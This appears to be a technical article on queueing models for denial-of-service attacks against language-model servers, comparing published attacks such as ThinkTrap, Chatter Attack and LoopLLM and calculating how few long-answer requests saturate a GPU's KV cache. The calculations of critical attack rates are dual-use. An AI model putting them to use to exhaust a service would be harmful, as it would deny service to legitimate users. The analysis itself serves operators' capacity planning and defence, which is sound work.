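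An operator can't tell from the loss probability alone what is causing the losses. In *A queueing analysis for the denial of service (DoS) attacks*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2007) use a two-dimensional Markov chain (a random process whose next state depends only on its present one) to calculate both the probability of losing a connection and the percentage of places that each kind of traffic occupies. In the simpler Erlang model, each stream's share of the occupied places equals its share of the offered load. At 1.5 attack requests per second, these make up 13% of all requests but hold more than 99.9% of the occupied places.

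The same measurement would help a language-model operator who can group requests by customer or account. A high share of the occupied slots doesn't prove an attack, because a legitimate customer sending long documents could also take up that many.

The usual remedies for SYN floods work less well for language models. Shortening the time limit from 75 seconds to 3 would let the server in this example tolerate about 37 attack requests per second, instead of 1.5, at 1% loss, and it would rarely affect a real client that confirms within a hundredth of a second. But many legitimate requests to a language model need minutes of computation, so a time limit strict enough to stop the attack would cut some of them off too. Servers can also use SYN cookies, which put the connection details into the reply so that the server doesn't have to reserve a place until the client confirms. Language models have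 no equivalent, because they need the KV cache to produce the answer.

The half-open connections in a SYN flood use hardly any processing time, whereas attack requests to a language model occupy slots and slow the other requests in the batch. A queueing model designed for SYN floods will therefore probably underestimate the damage.

### What a longer queue does

So far the slots have had no queue, and adding one helps with short bursts. Suppose that 70 of the 100 slots are busy when 50 ordinary requests arrive at once. Thirty can start immediately, and the other 20 wait in the queue instead of being refused. With all slots busy, the service completes about 10 ordinary requests per second while 7 new ones arrive, so the backlog shrinks by 3 per second and disappears in about 7 seconds.

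Under sustained overload the queue only delays the refusals. If requests arrive at rate λ and the service completes them at rate μ, a queue with K waiting places fills in about:

fill time = K / (λ − μ)

The earlier attack of 9 long requests a minute makes the backlog of the 100-slot service grow by about 56 requests a minute, so a queue with 100 places fills in under two minutes and one with 1,000 places in about 18 minutes. The service refuses nobody until the queue is full, which might give an operator enough time to notice the attack and respond.

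A request that takes the last place in the queue waits about 16 seconds if the queue has 100 places and about 2 minutes 40 seconds if it has 1,000. In both cases the service refuses roughly 13% of requests, because it completes only about 6.2 of the 7.15 that arrive each second. With no queue, it would refuse 17%, so the first waiting places save some requests by keeping the slots busy, while later ones lengthen the wait and save almost nothing. Some users will give up or resend their request during such a wait, which can make the overload worse.

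The single-server formula gives a loss of 33.7% at a utilisation of 1.5 when the system can hold K = 10 requests. Increasing K to 100 reduces the loss only to 33.3%, but raises the average time an admitted request spends in the system from about 8 service times to 98.

The image-classification experiments described earlier show the same limit on delay. Gu and colleagues simulated a cloud server with room for 64 requests, using service times measured on a GPU that averaged 27.4 milliseconds. A request that takes the last place should therefore finish within about 64 × 27.4 milliseconds, or 1.75 seconds. When the attack raised utilisation to about 1, the 99th-percentile response time for the ordinary requests the server accepted was between 1.64 and 1.74 seconds, depending on the arrival pattern.

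The tests covered Poisson arrivals, two kinds of regularly timed arrivals, and batches of four. Under attack, the arrival pattern made little difference to the delay because the queue was often nearly full. Without the attack, the delay ranged from 0.13 to 0.76 seconds depending on the pattern. The attack therefore multiplied the delay by between 2.3 and 12.8, with most of that variation coming from the baseline. An operator who assumes Poisson traffic might estimate the delay under attack about right but badly misjudge how much worse it is than usual.

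### From a place in the queue to a waiting time

The estimates of 16 seconds and 2 minutes 40 seconds divide the number of requests ahead by the completion rate. For a language model, it makes more sense to count tokens, since answers differ so much in length. Patke, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Queue Management for SLO-Oriented Large Language Model Serving*, use this estimate:

wait = output tokens still to be generated for the requests ahead / output tokens generated per second

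They tested it with three models of different sizes on Nvidia A100 GPUs, using requests from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Waiting time rose linearly with position in the queue, and the estimate explained 99% of the variation in waits. The estimate works without knowing the length of each answer in advance because long and short answers average out. With 100 independent requests ahead, the relative uncertainty in their total length is a tenth of that for a single request. The estimate is less accurate for short queues, where it tends to be too high.

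Their derivation also shows that length increases the wait in two ways. When answers are longer, the service has to generate more tokens for the requests ahead. Longer requests also take up more memory, so fewer fit in the batch and the service generates fewer tokens per second. If prompts and answers both double in length, the wait behind the same number of requests roughly quadruples.

The averaging works only if the requests in the queue resemble those the operator used to calculate the average. Patke and colleagues say their method underestimates completion times when answers are far longer than usual, and that they rarely saw this in chatbot or production data. An attack could make these underestimates common. Suppose 200 requests are waiting, answers average 300 tokens, and the service generates 3,000 tokens per second. The estimated wait for the next request is 20 seconds. If 10 of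 the 200 are attack requests that will produce 6,000 tokens each, the true wait is 39 seconds, before counting the effect of the smaller batch.

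## When long attack requests make other users wait

A user whose request the service accepts may still wait a long time for the first token. The wait depends on how the server divides its time. A few long attack requests can delay everyone if the server finishes one request before starting the next, but the same attack may do little harm if the server runs many requests side by side. Published experiments have found both outcomes.

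### One request at a time

For a single server with Poisson arrivals, exponential service times and an unlimited queue (M/M/1), the mean wait before service is:

W = E[S] × ρ / (1 − ρ)

*Vesta* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a single running copy of a language model to help decide where to send requests. The formula equals the average response time given earlier for such a server minus the mean service time.

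Exponential service times vary only moderately, so M/M/1 describes an attack with a few very long requests poorly. The Pollaczek–Khinchine formula allows service times of any distribution:

W = λE[S²] / (2(1 − ρ))

E[S²], the second moment of service time, is the average of the squared service times. Squaring gives long requests disproportionate weight. One 100-second request adds as much to the sum of squares as 10,000 one-second requests, although it takes only as long to serve as 100 of them.

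The service time is squared because a longer request delays more newcomers and delays each of them longer on average. A request of length S is in service for S seconds, and someone who arrives during that time finds S/2 seconds left on average. Multiplying the two gives S²/2. With λ requests per second, the average remaining time that a newcomer finds is λE[S²]/2, counting zero when the server is idle. The newcomer also waits for everyone already in the queue. By Little's law there are λW of them, and they need ρW seconds of service in total. So W = λE[S²]/2 + ρW, which rearranges to the formula.

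Suppose that 0.7 legitimate requests arrive per second and each takes 1 second. Without an attack, the mean wait is 1.2 seconds. An attacker then raises the utilisation from 0.7 to 0.8. The table shows how the wait depends on the length of the attack requests.

| Length of each attack request | Average time between attack requests | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 10 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 100 seconds | 4.3 seconds |
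| 100 seconds | 1,000 seconds | 27 seconds |
| 1,000 seconds | 10,000 seconds | 252 seconds |

Utilisation is the same in every row, so an operator who monitors only utilisation can't tell a 2-second wait from a 4-minute one. In the third row, the attacker sends about one request in 700.

The wait is also very uneven. While the server works on a 100-second request, about 70 ordinary requests arrive. It then completes one request per second while 0.7 more arrive each second, so it takes another 233 seconds to catch up. Each attack request therefore disrupts the service for about 333 seconds. Ordinary requests that arrive during these periods wait more than a minute on average. Roughly two-thirds arrive at other times and wait about a second, so the median wait would hardly reveal the attack.

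A service threshold based on waiting time can therefore lie far below the stability limit. If the operator wants a mean wait of at most 5 seconds, one 100-second attack request every 80 minutes reaches that threshold, at a utilisation of 0.72. The critical attack rate, at which the queue becomes unstable, is one request every five and a half minutes, about 14 times as high.

Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, apply the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula to a language-model server that handles requests one at a time, in order of arrival. Requests of several types arrive as a Poisson process. The service time for each type is a fixed overhead plus a constant time per reasoning token, and the operator chooses how many reasoning tokens each type gets. More tokens make a correct answer more likely, with diminishing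 returns, but lengthen the wait for everyone. Ozbas and Bastopcu prove that exactly one set of token budgets best balances accuracy against waiting time.

Ozbas and Bastopcu designed the model for ordinary traffic, but it also helps explain attacks. According to their equations, adding a second to a request of length *t* raises the mean wait, W, in proportion to *t* + W. In the example, an extra second on a 100-second attack request raises the mean wait about 4.6 times as much as an extra second on an ordinary request. Ozbas and Bastopcu also describe earlier work on the same kind of queue that found a limit on output length can greatly reduce delays while affecting only a small fraction of answers. In the example, cutting off every request at 20 seconds would reduce the mean wait from 27 seconds to about 2.

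Real waits can grow faster than these formulas suggest. Zou and colleagues replayed two one-hour records of agents' requests on a cluster with four GPUs for prefill and four for decode. When they kept each session on the same GPU, waiting took up 0.7 seconds of a 2.8-second TTFT at an average utilisation of 29%, and 2.7 seconds of a 5.5-second TTFT at 45%. Under M/M/1, the wait should double between those levels, but it nearly quadrupled. The two records contained different requests, which may explain part of the gap. Average utilisation also understates the load on the busiest GPU.

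### Many requests at once

Continuous batching breaks the assumption that each request waits for the one before it to finish. A closer model is limited processor sharing, in which up to *k* requests run together and share the server's capacity while the rest wait in order. Patel, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Delay*, use it to estimate TTFT. They assume Poisson arrivals, exponential service times and a server that completes μ requests per second in total, however many are running. The mean wait before a request starts to run is then:

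W = ρ^k / (μ − λ)

The total completion rate is the same as in M/M/1, so the probabilities for the number of requests present are also the same. But the first *k* requests are already running, and only those beyond *k* wait. With *k* = 1, the formula gives the M/M/1 wait. The table compares the two models for a server that can complete one request per second.

| Utilisation (ρ) | Mean wait, one at a time | Mean wait, up to 25 together |
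|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 0.9 | 9 seconds | 0.7 seconds |
| 0.95 | 19 seconds | 5.5 seconds |
| 0.99 | 99 seconds | 78 seconds |

Sharing nearly eliminates the wait at moderate utilisation but helps much less close to the stability limit. It also adds no capacity. At a utilisation of 0.8, the average request spends 5 seconds in the system with or without sharing. With sharing, it spends almost all of that time running slowly instead of waiting to start, so the user sees a short TTFT and a longer TPOT.

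Sharing makes the biggest difference when some requests are very long. If *k* is so large that nobody waits, a request that would take *x* seconds alone takes *x*/(1 − ρ) seconds on average, regardless of how long the other requests are. In the earlier example, an ordinary one-second request then takes 3.3 seconds without the attack and 5 seconds with it, while the attacker's 100-second requests take 500 seconds. The server that takes one request at a time is slightly faster for ordinary users before the attack, at about 2.2 seconds including the wait, but much slower during it, at 28 seconds.

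Patel and colleagues compared their formula with measurements of Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, on one H100 GPU. Time to first token followed the formula with *k* = 25, while an average of 25.7 requests were running. This supports the formula only loosely, because *k* is supposed to be the maximum number of running requests, and an average can't exceed the maximum. *k* seems to be more a fitted number than a real limit.

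Simulating the batches that the server will run before a new request gets its first token predicted the wait with an average error of about 5%. A simpler estimate, which divides the prompt tokens waiting for prefill by the server's prefill speed, was off by 85%. It ignores requests already in decode, which compete with the new request's prefill for the same GPU. Long requests can therefore delay another user's first token even when there is no queue.

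An attack also violates the assumption of exponential service times. If long requests hold 20 of the 25 places for several minutes, other users must share the remaining five, and the formula will probably underestimate their wait. Total capacity isn't fixed either, since it grows with batch size.

The slot model used for the 100-slot service makes the opposite simplification, namely that requests don't slow each other down at all. If that service has an unlimited queue, the chance that a request has to wait follows from the Erlang B blocking probability, B:

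probability of waiting = B / (1 − ρ(1 − B))

With four 300-second attack requests a minute, utilisation is 0.9 and B is 2.7%, so about 22% of requests wait. The mean wait over all requests is about 0.3 seconds if service times are exponential. A standard rough correction for the mixture of 10-second and 300-second requests raises this mean to 0.8 seconds. Most users would hardly notice a wait this short, although the attack has reached two-thirds of its critical rate.

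### When continuous batching isolates other users

*Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* reports an experiment that supports this account. The researchers ran the model Qwen3-8B with vLLM on a 48 GB Nvidia L40S GPU, with a batch size of 16. When 50% to 75% of the requests came from LoopLLM, an earlier attack that produces very long answers, normal users' time to first token (TTFT) rose by only 3–5.7%.

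Their TPOT rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%, but the long requests didn't keep anyone out. Measurements inside the GPU traced the slowdown to the operation that reads the KV cache, which took longer as the cache filled. Operations that don't depend on the cache took the same time as before.

Proposition 1 of the same paper gives a theoretical limit on this effect. For one attack request and a batch size of B (here a number of slots, not a blocking probability), it states:

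increase in other users' mean TTFT ≤ prefill time of the attack request / B

If the prefill takes 100 milliseconds and the batch size B is 16, the increase is at most 6.25 milliseconds. The length of the attacker's answer doesn't appear in the formula. The argument is that the attack request takes up one slot, while normal requests continue to enter and leave the other B − 1.

The proposition's premises are that there is no memory pressure and that utilisation is below 1 − 1/B, which is about 0.94 for a batch of 16. The limit on utilisation is meant to ensure spare slots, but it is probably too weak.

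Suppose that legitimate requests have exponential service times with a mean of 5 seconds and occupy 13 of the 16 slots on average. One attack request that never finishes raises utilisation from 0.81 to 0.875, which the proposition's premise still allows. It leaves legitimate users 15 slots, and in the slot model their mean wait rises from 0.56 to 1.24 seconds, an increase about 100 times the proposition's limit. The proof includes only a share of the attack request's prefill time and omits the queue that forms when traffic randomly peaks with one fewer slot available. If legitimate requests need only 6 slots, the same attack adds less than a millisecond to the mean wait, and the proposition holds easily.

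Spare slots matter even more when there are several attack requests. If 12 attack requests hold 12 of the 16 slots, legitimate traffic that needs only 3 slots waits about 2.5 seconds on average. The small increase in the experiment therefore suggests that normal users had plenty of spare slots, even when most requests were attacks.

### An attack that crippled a server

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a very different outcome in *ThinkTrap*. They ran an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs, consumer cards from 2018, using Transformers, a general-purpose library for running models. They sent 100 attack prompts at 10 a minute and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Latency climbed throughout the test. Memory use on the busiest GPU rose from at most 4 GB to 8 GB, and after the 80th prompt many requests failed or timed out.

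Li and colleagues estimate that each prompt caused about four minutes of computation. By Little's law, 10 requests arriving per minute and taking four minutes each keep 40 in progress. This fits their observation that latency rose almost linearly until the 40th prompt and then slightly more slowly, as the earliest requests finished. However, they apparently inferred the four minutes from that same bend in the latency curve, so the agreement isn't an independent check.

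Memory use kept rising until requests began to fail around the eighth minute, probably because the requests slowed each other down, so each took longer and more accumulated. If every request had continued to take four minutes, the number in progress would have levelled off at about 40, and memory use would have stopped rising.

The same test with shorter answers gives a clue about the server's capacity. Performance still fell significantly when Li and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, but it stayed stable with a limit of 128. At 10 requests a minute, these limits allow at most 43 and 21 output tokens per second. If overload caused the slowdown at 256 tokens, the server's capacity was between those two rates, and ten ordinary answers of 300 tokens a minute would also have overloaded it. By comparison, the L40S in the isolation experiment would have generated about 200 tokens per second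 if all 16 requests were running. The comparison is rough, since requests that share a GPU can slow each other down even when the server isn't overloaded.

It is also unclear how much the attack delayed other users in this test. The description mentions only attack prompts, so the latency figures may be for the attacker's own requests.

In the paper's introduction, Li and colleagues describe a different set-up, a private server with 16 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors, attacked with only five requests a minute. Latency rose by up to 100 times and throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. These figures are reciprocals, so they may reflect a single measurement. Conference slides also titled *ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeat them for an unspecified "multi-GPU server" at 5–10 requests a minute, and list a maximum output of 4,096 tokens. The paper's defence tests used a third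 machine and a much larger model. The 100-fold increase therefore shouldn't be combined with the request rate, output limit or hardware of the test on consumer GPUs.

### A slowdown with memory to spare

In *Chatter Attack*, Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) attacked a server more like the one in the isolation experiment. They ran a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with vLLM on one Nvidia A800 GPU, with a limit of 16,384 output tokens. The server received 20 requests a minute, two of which were attack requests. The time to first token rose to two to three times its normal level, and generation slowed from about 80 tokens per second to less than 60.

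For a variant of the attack, Miao and colleagues give more exact figures:

| | Normal traffic | With 10% attack requests |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in progress | 2.2 | 17.4 |
| Share of KV cache in use | 0.1% | 17.3% |
| TTFT | 22.4 milliseconds | 40.1 milliseconds |
| Tokens per second | 78.8 | 60.3 |

The KV cache was less than a fifth full, so memory saturation can't explain the slowdown. Slower processing steps explain only part of the 18-millisecond rise in TTFT, which hardly any user would notice. If the last row gives the speed of each request, which is the most plausible reading, a step took about 13 milliseconds in normal traffic and 17 during the attack.

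The server had 17.4 requests in progress, more than Little's law implies for these figures. At 60 tokens per second, an answer of the maximum length takes about four and a half minutes, so two attack requests a minute should keep at most nine in progress. Ordinary requests should add two or three. Perhaps generation was much slower during parts of the test, or the attack requests arrived in clusters.

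The effects of the defences also suggest that results varied considerably between runs. When Miao and colleagues halved the maximum output to 8,192 tokens, the number of requests in progress fell to 6.2, as expected if long answers caused most of the load. A limit of 20 requests a minute per user left the number at 16.4, also as expected, since the whole attack sent only two requests a minute. But when the server ended suspicious requests early, the number rose to 26. Miao and colleagues attribute this to new attack requests taking up the freed capacity, but at a fixed arrival rate, ending requests sooner should reduce the number in progress.

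They also report noticeable fluctuations in latency when only 1% of requests came from the attacker. At that rate, the attacker sent one request every five minutes, so usually at most one would have been running at a time. Without repeated runs, such a small effect is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation.

### Why the results differ

The results of the isolation experiment and the Chatter Attack test differ less in milliseconds than in percentages. In the main tests of *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, the same Qwen model had a normal TTFT of 150 milliseconds. If it was similar in the isolation experiment, the 3–5.7% rise there was about 5 to 9 milliseconds, compared with 18 in the Chatter Attack test. The change on the A800 looks dramatic as a percentage because the starting value was low. Both servers used continuous batching, and in both tests long requests slowed other users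 slightly without making them queue for long.

ThinkTrap is harder to reconcile with the other two, perhaps partly because of its software. Standard text generation with Transformers doesn't regroup requests after every step as vLLM does. If the test server worked that way, its users had little of the protection that continuous batching provides. The server probably didn't run requests one at a time, because GPU memory use grew as prompts arrived, and waiting requests don't fill the KV cache. More likely, many requests ran together and competed inefficiently for the GPUs.

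Memory size is a weaker explanation, because four RTX 2080 Ti GPUs have 44 GB in total, almost as much as the L40S. How the software used that memory may have mattered more, since vLLM can delay new requests when little memory is left.

The best evidence that memory matters comes from *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*. In its main tests, LoopLLM raised mean TTFT from 0.15 to 1.80 seconds. There were 1,104 preemptions, a sign that the KV cache had filled up. The isolation experiment used the same attack, model and serving software, but probably not the same traffic. TPOT rose by 5 milliseconds, or 7%, in that experiment, which implies a normal TPOT of about 70 milliseconds, twice the 35 milliseconds in the main tests.

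Load may explain even more of the difference. Proposition 1 applies only below the stability limit, while the ThinkTrap server was probably far above it. Above that limit, a good scheduling method can only raise the server's capacity or decide who waits. ThinkTrap therefore doesn't show that 10 such requests a minute would cripple a modern GPU running vLLM. The isolation experiment also doesn't show that users would remain protected if legitimate traffic filled most of the slots. The tests differ in hardware, software, model and traffic, so comparing them can't show how much each factor contributed.

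According to the Chatter Attack figures, two attack requests a minute filled about 17% of the server's KV cache. As a rough estimate, about 12 a minute would fill it if cache use grows in proportion to the attack rate. Fewer would be enough if the requests slow each other down.

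## The saturation point set by GPU memory

To improve on the rough estimate for the Chatter Attack server, we have to include how much memory each request holds and for how long. Nie and colleagues built their queueing model around this combination and tested its predictions on real GPUs.

### Memory-time

Memory-time is the number of KV-cache tokens a request holds, summed over all its processing steps. Its unit is the token-step, which is one token held for one step. Suppose a prompt has 6 tokens, the service reads it in chunks of 3, and the answer has 2 tokens. The request holds 3 tokens in the first step, then 6, 7 and 8, so its memory-time is 24 token-steps.

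For a prompt of *s* tokens read in chunks of ŝ, the prefill steps add ŝ + 2ŝ + … + *s*. The decode steps for an answer of *o* tokens add (*s* + 1) + (*s* + 2) + … + (*s* + *o*). The total is:

g = [(1 + s/ŝ)s + 2os + (1 + o)o] / 2

The middle term is there because the prompt stays in the cache while the model writes the answer. The last term comes from the answer's tokens, which also accumulate in the cache, and it grows with the square of the answer's length. Doubling a long answer therefore nearly quadruples its memory-time.

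Long prompts use much less GPU memory over time than long answers, because the service reads a prompt hundreds of tokens at a time but writes an answer one token at a time. If it reads prompts in chunks of 512 tokens, a request with a prompt of 8,192 tokens and an answer of 512 uses about 4.4 million token-steps of GPU memory. Swapping the two lengths raises this to 37.8 million, with the same total number of tokens.

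Schedulers can use the same quantity to decide which request to run first. *Geometry-Aware Online Scheduling for LLM Serving* (2026) calls it a request's "volume" and proposes running the requests with the smallest volumes first. The scheduler then needs at least a rough estimate of each answer's length in advance.

### Capacity and the two theorems

If the cache holds M tokens and each step takes *b* seconds, the GPU can supply at most M/*b* token-steps per second. Dividing this by the mean memory-time of a request, E[g], gives the capacity in requests per second:

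μ = M / (b E[g])

Nie and colleagues prove two theorems about this rate. If requests arrive faster than μ, the number in the system grows without bound under any scheduling policy. The queue is stable if requests arrive more slowly than μ(1 − δ), where δ is the final size of the largest possible request, *s* + *o*, as a share of M. Neither theorem covers arrival rates between the two limits.

The proof of the first theorem compares the work that arrives with the work the GPU can do. Over T seconds, new requests bring λT E[g] token-steps of work on average, and the GPU can complete at most TM/*b*. When λ exceeds μ, the shortfall grows in proportion to T, whatever order the scheduler chooses.

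The second theorem requires a work-conserving scheduler, which never leaves capacity idle while a waiting request could use it. Here, it keeps processing the requests already running and admits the next one whenever it fits in memory.

The proof tracks the total memory-time that all requests in the system still need. A step in which the running requests hold U tokens reduces this total by U. When the backlog is large, the running requests hold at least M(1 − δ) tokens. Otherwise more than δM tokens would be free, which is enough for any request, and a work-conserving scheduler would already have added another. Each such step removes at least M(1 − δ) token-steps, while new requests add λ*b*E[g] on average. Below the second limit, a large backlog therefore tends to shrink, and by the Foster–Lyapunov criterion it keeps returning to a limited range.

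### Tests on real GPUs

Nie and colleagues ran Meta's Llama-3-8B with vLLM on Nvidia A100 GPUs. The cache of one GPU held about 131,000 tokens, and vLLM processed prompts in chunks of 512 tokens. For the main tests, the researchers drew prompt and output lengths at random, using several ratios of prompt to output. They also used LongBench v2, a set of 503 difficult questions about long texts.

For each workload, they first measured the typical step time and put it into the formula. They then sent requests faster than the GPU could complete them and measured the completion rate, leaving out the start and end of each run.

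| Workload (prompt : output) | Predicted requests per second | Measured requests per second | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 3.26 | 3.39 | 3.7% |
| 2:1 | 3.96 | 3.65 | 8.4% |
| 1:2 | 2.90 | 2.97 | 2.3% |
| 2:1, then 1:2 | 3.39 | 3.14 | 7.9% |
| LongBench v2 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 8.0% |
| 1:1 on eight GPUs | 25.8 | 26.7 | 3.4% |

The queue behaved as predicted on either side of the limit. With the 1:1 workload on one GPU, usually no more than 5 requests were waiting at arrival rates of 1 and 3 per second, but the queue grew steadily at 5 per second. With eight GPUs, the queue stayed at 13 or below when 24 requests arrived per second and grew steadily at 40.

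The 2:1 and 1:2 workloads show why memory-time is more useful than token count. Requests in both average about 1,610 tokens, but those in the 1:2 workload need 74% more memory-time, and the GPU completed 19% fewer of them per second. The drop was smaller than the extra memory-time alone would cause because steps in the 1:2 workload were shorter, at 33.7 milliseconds instead of 43.0.

The formula overestimated capacity for the 2:1 workload and for the workload that changed from 2:1 to 1:2 halfway through. Overestimates are more dangerous for an operator than underestimates. For the changing workload, Nie and colleagues' averaging rule gives 3.35 requests per second rather than the 3.39 they report, which would reduce the overestimate to 6.7%. That test ran one kind of traffic after the other, so it is only weak evidence about an attack in which long and short requests share the GPU.

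The step time is hard to summarise when prompts are much longer than answers. In an additional test with a prompt-to-answer length ratio of 8:1, about 30% of steps took much longer than the rest. Nie and colleagues therefore left out the slowest steps before averaging. Leaving out 5% gave a prediction 9.0% below the measured capacity, and leaving out 10% gave one 7.2% above it. Both predictions are close, but an operator wouldn't know in advance which percentage to leave out.

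### A long-answer attack on one GPU

The formula also gives a critical attack rate. Nie and colleagues did not study attacks, so the numbers below are calculated from their formula, not measured in an experiment. The calculation uses the cache of 131,000 tokens, chunks of 512 and step time of 0.0372 seconds from the 1:1 test.

Suppose an ordinary request has 512 prompt tokens and 256 output tokens. Its memory-time is 164,480 token-steps, and one GPU can complete 21.4 such requests per second. An attack request with the same prompt but 8,192 output tokens has a memory-time of about 37.75 million token-steps. Its output is 32 times as long, but its memory-time is about 230 times as large, so the GPU can complete only 5.6 such requests per minute.

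If legitimate traffic uses 70% of capacity, about 15 ordinary requests arrive per second. The remaining 30% can serve about 1.7 attack requests per minute. The largest request takes up 6.6% of the cache, so the second theorem guarantees stability only up to about 1.3 attack requests per minute.

| Output tokens per attack request | Memory-time relative to an ordinary request | Attack requests per minute that reach the limit | Attack requests per minute with guaranteed stability |
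|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1 | 385 | 378 |
| 1,024 | 6.4 | 60 | 58 |
| 4,096 | 64 | 6.0 | 5.3 |
| 8,192 | 230 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 16,384 | 867 | 0.44 | 0.25 |

The two longest rows exceed the 8,192 tokens that the original Llama-3-8B accepts in total. They are more realistic for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B, which stores the same amount of data per token and accepts much longer texts.

A model that treats the GPU as a fixed number of identical slots would leave out most of this effect. An ordinary request runs for about 9.6 seconds and holds 640 tokens on average, so the cache has room for about 205 at once. The 8,192-token attack request runs for 305 seconds, 32 times as long, and holds 4,608 tokens on average, 7.2 times as many. An operator who assumed 205 slots would calculate a critical rate of 12 requests a minute instead of 1.7.

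At the limit, eight or nine attack requests are in progress on average, alongside about 143 ordinary ones. The attack raises the number of tokens processed per second by about 2% and average memory use from 70% to 100%.

If the true capacity is 8% below the prediction, as in the 2:1 test, the same legitimate traffic leaves room for about 1.25 attack requests a minute, 26% fewer than predicted.

### When steps take different times

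The formula uses a single step time for all traffic. Nie and colleagues argue that this is reasonable near the stability limit, where the cache is almost full and the GPU does roughly the same work at every step. In their 1:1 test, more than 80% of steps took nearly the same time.

Li, Wang and Si (2026), in *Asymptotic Optimality of cμ-Rule for LLM Inference Scheduling under Memory Constraint*, call this assumption "restrictive". They measured about 20,000 steps on an Nvidia H800 GPU and fitted the formula:

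step time = fixed time + time per prompt token + time per cache token read or written

In the fitted model, each step took a fixed 7.8 milliseconds, plus 0.023 milliseconds for each prompt token and 0.041 for every thousand tokens in the cache. A step that only decodes would take 7.8 milliseconds with an almost empty cache and 13.2 with 131,000 tokens in use. Reading a chunk of 512 prompt tokens would add another 11.6 milliseconds, nearly doubling the 13.2-millisecond step. The fit explained almost all of the variation in step time, but its typical error of 2.3 milliseconds is considerable for the shortest steps.

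When the cache is full, Li and colleagues calculate the GPU time each request uses from its computation time, its memory access time and a share of the fixed time. For the two requests in the attack example, with the same cache size, their formula gives about 0.028 seconds for the ordinary request and 3.8 seconds for the long one. The ratio is 136 instead of 230 because both requests need the same computation for their prompts, and this makes up a much larger share of the ordinary request's GPU time.

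Using a single step time can therefore exaggerate the effect of long answers relative to ordinary traffic and overstate how many ordinary requests a GPU can complete. The 21.4 ordinary requests per second in the example contain about 16,400 tokens, three times as many as the A100 processed per second in the 1:1 test. That GPU may have had computing power to spare, but processing so many more prompts would probably make each step longer.

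### Large requests, swapping and timing

The second theorem is most useful when even the largest request needs only a small part of the cache. In the 1:1 test, the largest possible request took up 2.4% of the cache. Some models now accept around 131,000 tokens in a single request, which would fill the cache in the example. δ would then be 1, and the theorem would guarantee nothing, though the queue might still be stable. Even extremely rare requests of that size would make the theorem uninformative, because δ depends on the largest possible request and not on how often one arrives.

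The model also assumes that when the GPU runs out of space, the service can move a request's cache to ordinary computer memory without any loss of performance. Nie and colleagues say this rarely happens in practice. But *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* recorded more than a thousand preemptions in its main tests, and a simulation in *Service-Induced Congestion in Memory-Constrained LLM Serving* suggests that preemptions can substantially reduce performance.

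In the simulation, 300 requests arrived per second, far more than the service could complete. When the scheduler admitted every request that fit in memory, it made 2,232 evictions and completed 42.7 requests per second. When it admitted at most five new requests per step, it made no evictions and completed 54.8 per second. Filling the memory as quickly as possible therefore reduced capacity by 22%. If the GPU in the attack example lost as much capacity, an attacker would need only about 0.4 long requests a minute to reach the limit, instead of 1.7. Losses should be smaller at moderate loads, since the cache is full less often.

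Nie and colleagues assume that the number of arrivals in one step doesn't depend on the number in another, and that request lengths all follow one distribution. A steady stream of attack requests fits these assumptions if the operator includes their lengths in that distribution, but coordinated requests don't.

Requests that start together also reach their full size together. In the attack example, legitimate traffic leaves about 39,000 tokens of the cache free on average. Five of the long requests started at once would need more than 43,000 tokens at the end of their run, so they could briefly fill the cache. One such burst an hour would add only 1.5% to the average load.

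### Limits on tokens and batch size

Dai, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents*, leave memory out of their main model and focus on computation. They assume that the time for a step depends on the number of tokens processed in it, and that the service limits this number with a token budget. They prove that the queue is stable if:

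arrival rate × mean tokens per request < token budget / time for a full step

If the left side is larger, the backlog grows under any scheduler. The stability result requires a work-conserving scheduler, which here means one that fills the token budget whenever enough tokens are ready. The scheduler also must not keep old requests waiting indefinitely while newer ones make progress.

Under this model, the long request in the attack example creates only about 11 times the load of the ordinary one, because it has 8,704 tokens instead of 768. The ratio is 11 or 230 depending on which bottleneck is assumed. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of step time becomes inaccurate for long answers or very large batches, when reading the cache takes more of the time. Memory-time is therefore the better measure for attacks with long answers.

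Their results also show that the scheduler can reduce capacity well below what the hardware allows. Orca is work-conserving in their sense, and so is Sarathi-Serve, which mixes chunks of prompts with decode. The original vLLM is not, because each step processes either prefill or decode. In an experiment with the 34-billion-parameter model CodeLlama on an A100, the original vLLM's queue kept growing when requests arrived at 14 per second. Newer versions of vLLM that read prompts in chunks don't have this problem.

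Many services also limit the number of requests in a batch, a limit that the formula of Nie and colleagues doesn't include. Suppose the GPU in the attack example can run at most 128 requests at once and ordinary traffic fills 70% of these slots. The remaining 38 or so slots would allow 7.6 long requests a minute. But the ordinary requests hold about 57,000 tokens in memory, which leaves room for only about 16 long requests at a time, or 3.1 a minute. The operator should calculate both limits and use the lower one.

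Dai and colleagues found that a limit on batch size can make a work-conserving scheduler unstable. In their experiment, CodeLlama could run at most 100 requests at once, and requests with 290 prompt tokens and 990 output tokens arrived at regular intervals. Sarathi-Serve kept up with a token budget of 128 per step but fell behind with a budget of 1,024. The larger budget let it finish prompts sooner, so requests in decode filled all 100 places. Each of these requests adds only one token per step, so the GPU processed fewer tokens per step than it could have. The researchers chose a load at the limit of what the service could handle, so the effect may be smaller in normal operation.

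Agents that use several models can cause another kind of failure, in which the system is unstable even though every server's utilisation is below 1 and there is no attack. Dai and colleagues simulated two servers, each at 90% utilisation, with some tasks passing from the first to the second and others going the opposite way. The backlog grew without bound when each server gave priority to tasks that had already visited the other one. Reversing the priorities made the system stable.

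### Controlling how quickly requests start

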